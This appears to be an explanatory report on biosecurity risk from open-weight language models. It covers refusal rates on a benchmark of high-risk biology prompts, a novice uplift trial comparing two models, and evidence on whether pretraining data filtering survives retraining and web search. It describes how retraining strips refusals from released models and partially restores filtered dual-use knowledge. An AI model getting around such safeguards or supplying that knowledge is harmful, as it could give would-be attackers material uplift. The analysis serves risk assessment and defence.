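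Many open-weight models answer dangerous questions without any retraining. SecureBio's BioTIER includes 398 high-risk prompts that SecureBio thinks models for the general public should refuse. When Reflection AI gave them to 13 open-weight models, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. BioTIER measures only whether a model answers, so some of the answers may have been wrong or useless.

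### Beam and Kimi K3

Before releasing Beam in November 2026, Reflection AI compared it with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, in a trial with 20 people who had no background in science or engineering and no more than an undergraduate education. Ten people used each model, without knowing which one it was. They had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using only the model, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

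A specialist marked each plan against 14 weighted requirements. These made up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in the right order.

| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| People who scored zero | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Highest score | 56 | About 4 |

Most of the difference comes from one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's mean would have been about 1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant.

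The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial could not establish this. Everyone had a model, so there was no internet-only group to measure uplift against. A security assessment also has to consider the most successful novices, not just the typical one. If one person in a group of ten did well, the true share of novices who would do well could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. No one in the Beam group scored highly, but this doesn't rule out a serious risk. If a quarter of novices could do well with Beam, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

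Refusals may explain some of Beam's lower score, since it refuses far more high-risk requests than Kimi K3 does. In that case, the result is weaker evidence of what Beam knows, and retraining could reduce the difference. The unrealistic setting could also have lowered both groups' scores, because a real attacker would have weeks instead of five hours and could use the internet.

Reflection AI used the trial to judge Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models, and rated it "Limited". Meta used a similar comparison for Code World Model. When each release is judged against earlier ones, small increases can add up. If ten releases in a row each raised an attacker's chance of success by 5%, which might seem immaterial each time, the chance would end up 63% higher.

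### Does filtering the training data still work?

Retraining easily removes a model's refusals because the model still has the hazardous knowledge. Filtering removes hazardous documents before pretraining and is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge. It is therefore one of the few protections that could survive the release of a model's parameters.

The strongest evidence for filtering hazardous text out of training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by retraining them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, about as much text as 2,500 books.

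These models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and Beam has more than 70 times as many. Filtering may work even better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced larger models' ability in the excluded subject more than smaller models', though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. It also cites evidence that undoing a filter takes orders of magnitude more retraining than undoing other safeguards.

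Results for specialised biology models are less reassuring. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later retrained it on some of the missing data, which improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability this restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

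Reasoning could weaken a filter if a model worked out the missing facts from general science. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly for hazardous biology, but research on ordinary facts suggests the effect is limited. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking let models supply only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

Web search is a bigger problem. *Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would after a search. Li and colleagues similarly found, in an experiment with ordinary science, that small models did much better on GPQA when given the relevant facts.

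How much search helps a filtered model depends on whether the fact it lacks is online, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. As in the earlier illustration, suppose a question needs one fact and five steps of reasoning, each 98% reliable. An unfiltered model recalls the fact 60% of the time and succeeds 54% of the time. Filtering cuts recall to 10%, and reasoning recovers the fact in a tenth of the remaining cases, so the model has the fact 19% of the time and succeeds 17% of the time. If a search finds the fact in 80% of the cases where the model still lacks it, success rises to about 75%. If the fact is not online, success stays at 17%.

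Search barely helped GPT-6 Astra on World-Class Biology, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what it could have looked up. A model trained on filtered data would have more to gain from the web, but it would still have to find and recognise the right source. Much of what virologists know about failed experiments is scattered across papers and forums, so a model trained on all of it may give better advice than one that retrieves a few pages when asked.

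The other difficulty is deciding what to remove. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) recommends excluding only a tiny set of the most dangerous topics from training data. It would restrict a broader set of dual-use methods to vetted scientists and leave the rest of biology open to everyone. A filter this narrow would do little harm to medicine, but it would leave in most of the general virology that helps a person fix a failed experiment. Removing that virology as well would make the model less useful to the researchers who need it most.

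A company that wanted to serve both groups through filtering alone would have to train two models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes an alternative technique that can produce two versions, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it.

Not all developers have adopted targeted filtering. Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text, and plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm in future models. Filtering one model's training data also does little to stop an attacker who can download an unfiltered model that scores as well.
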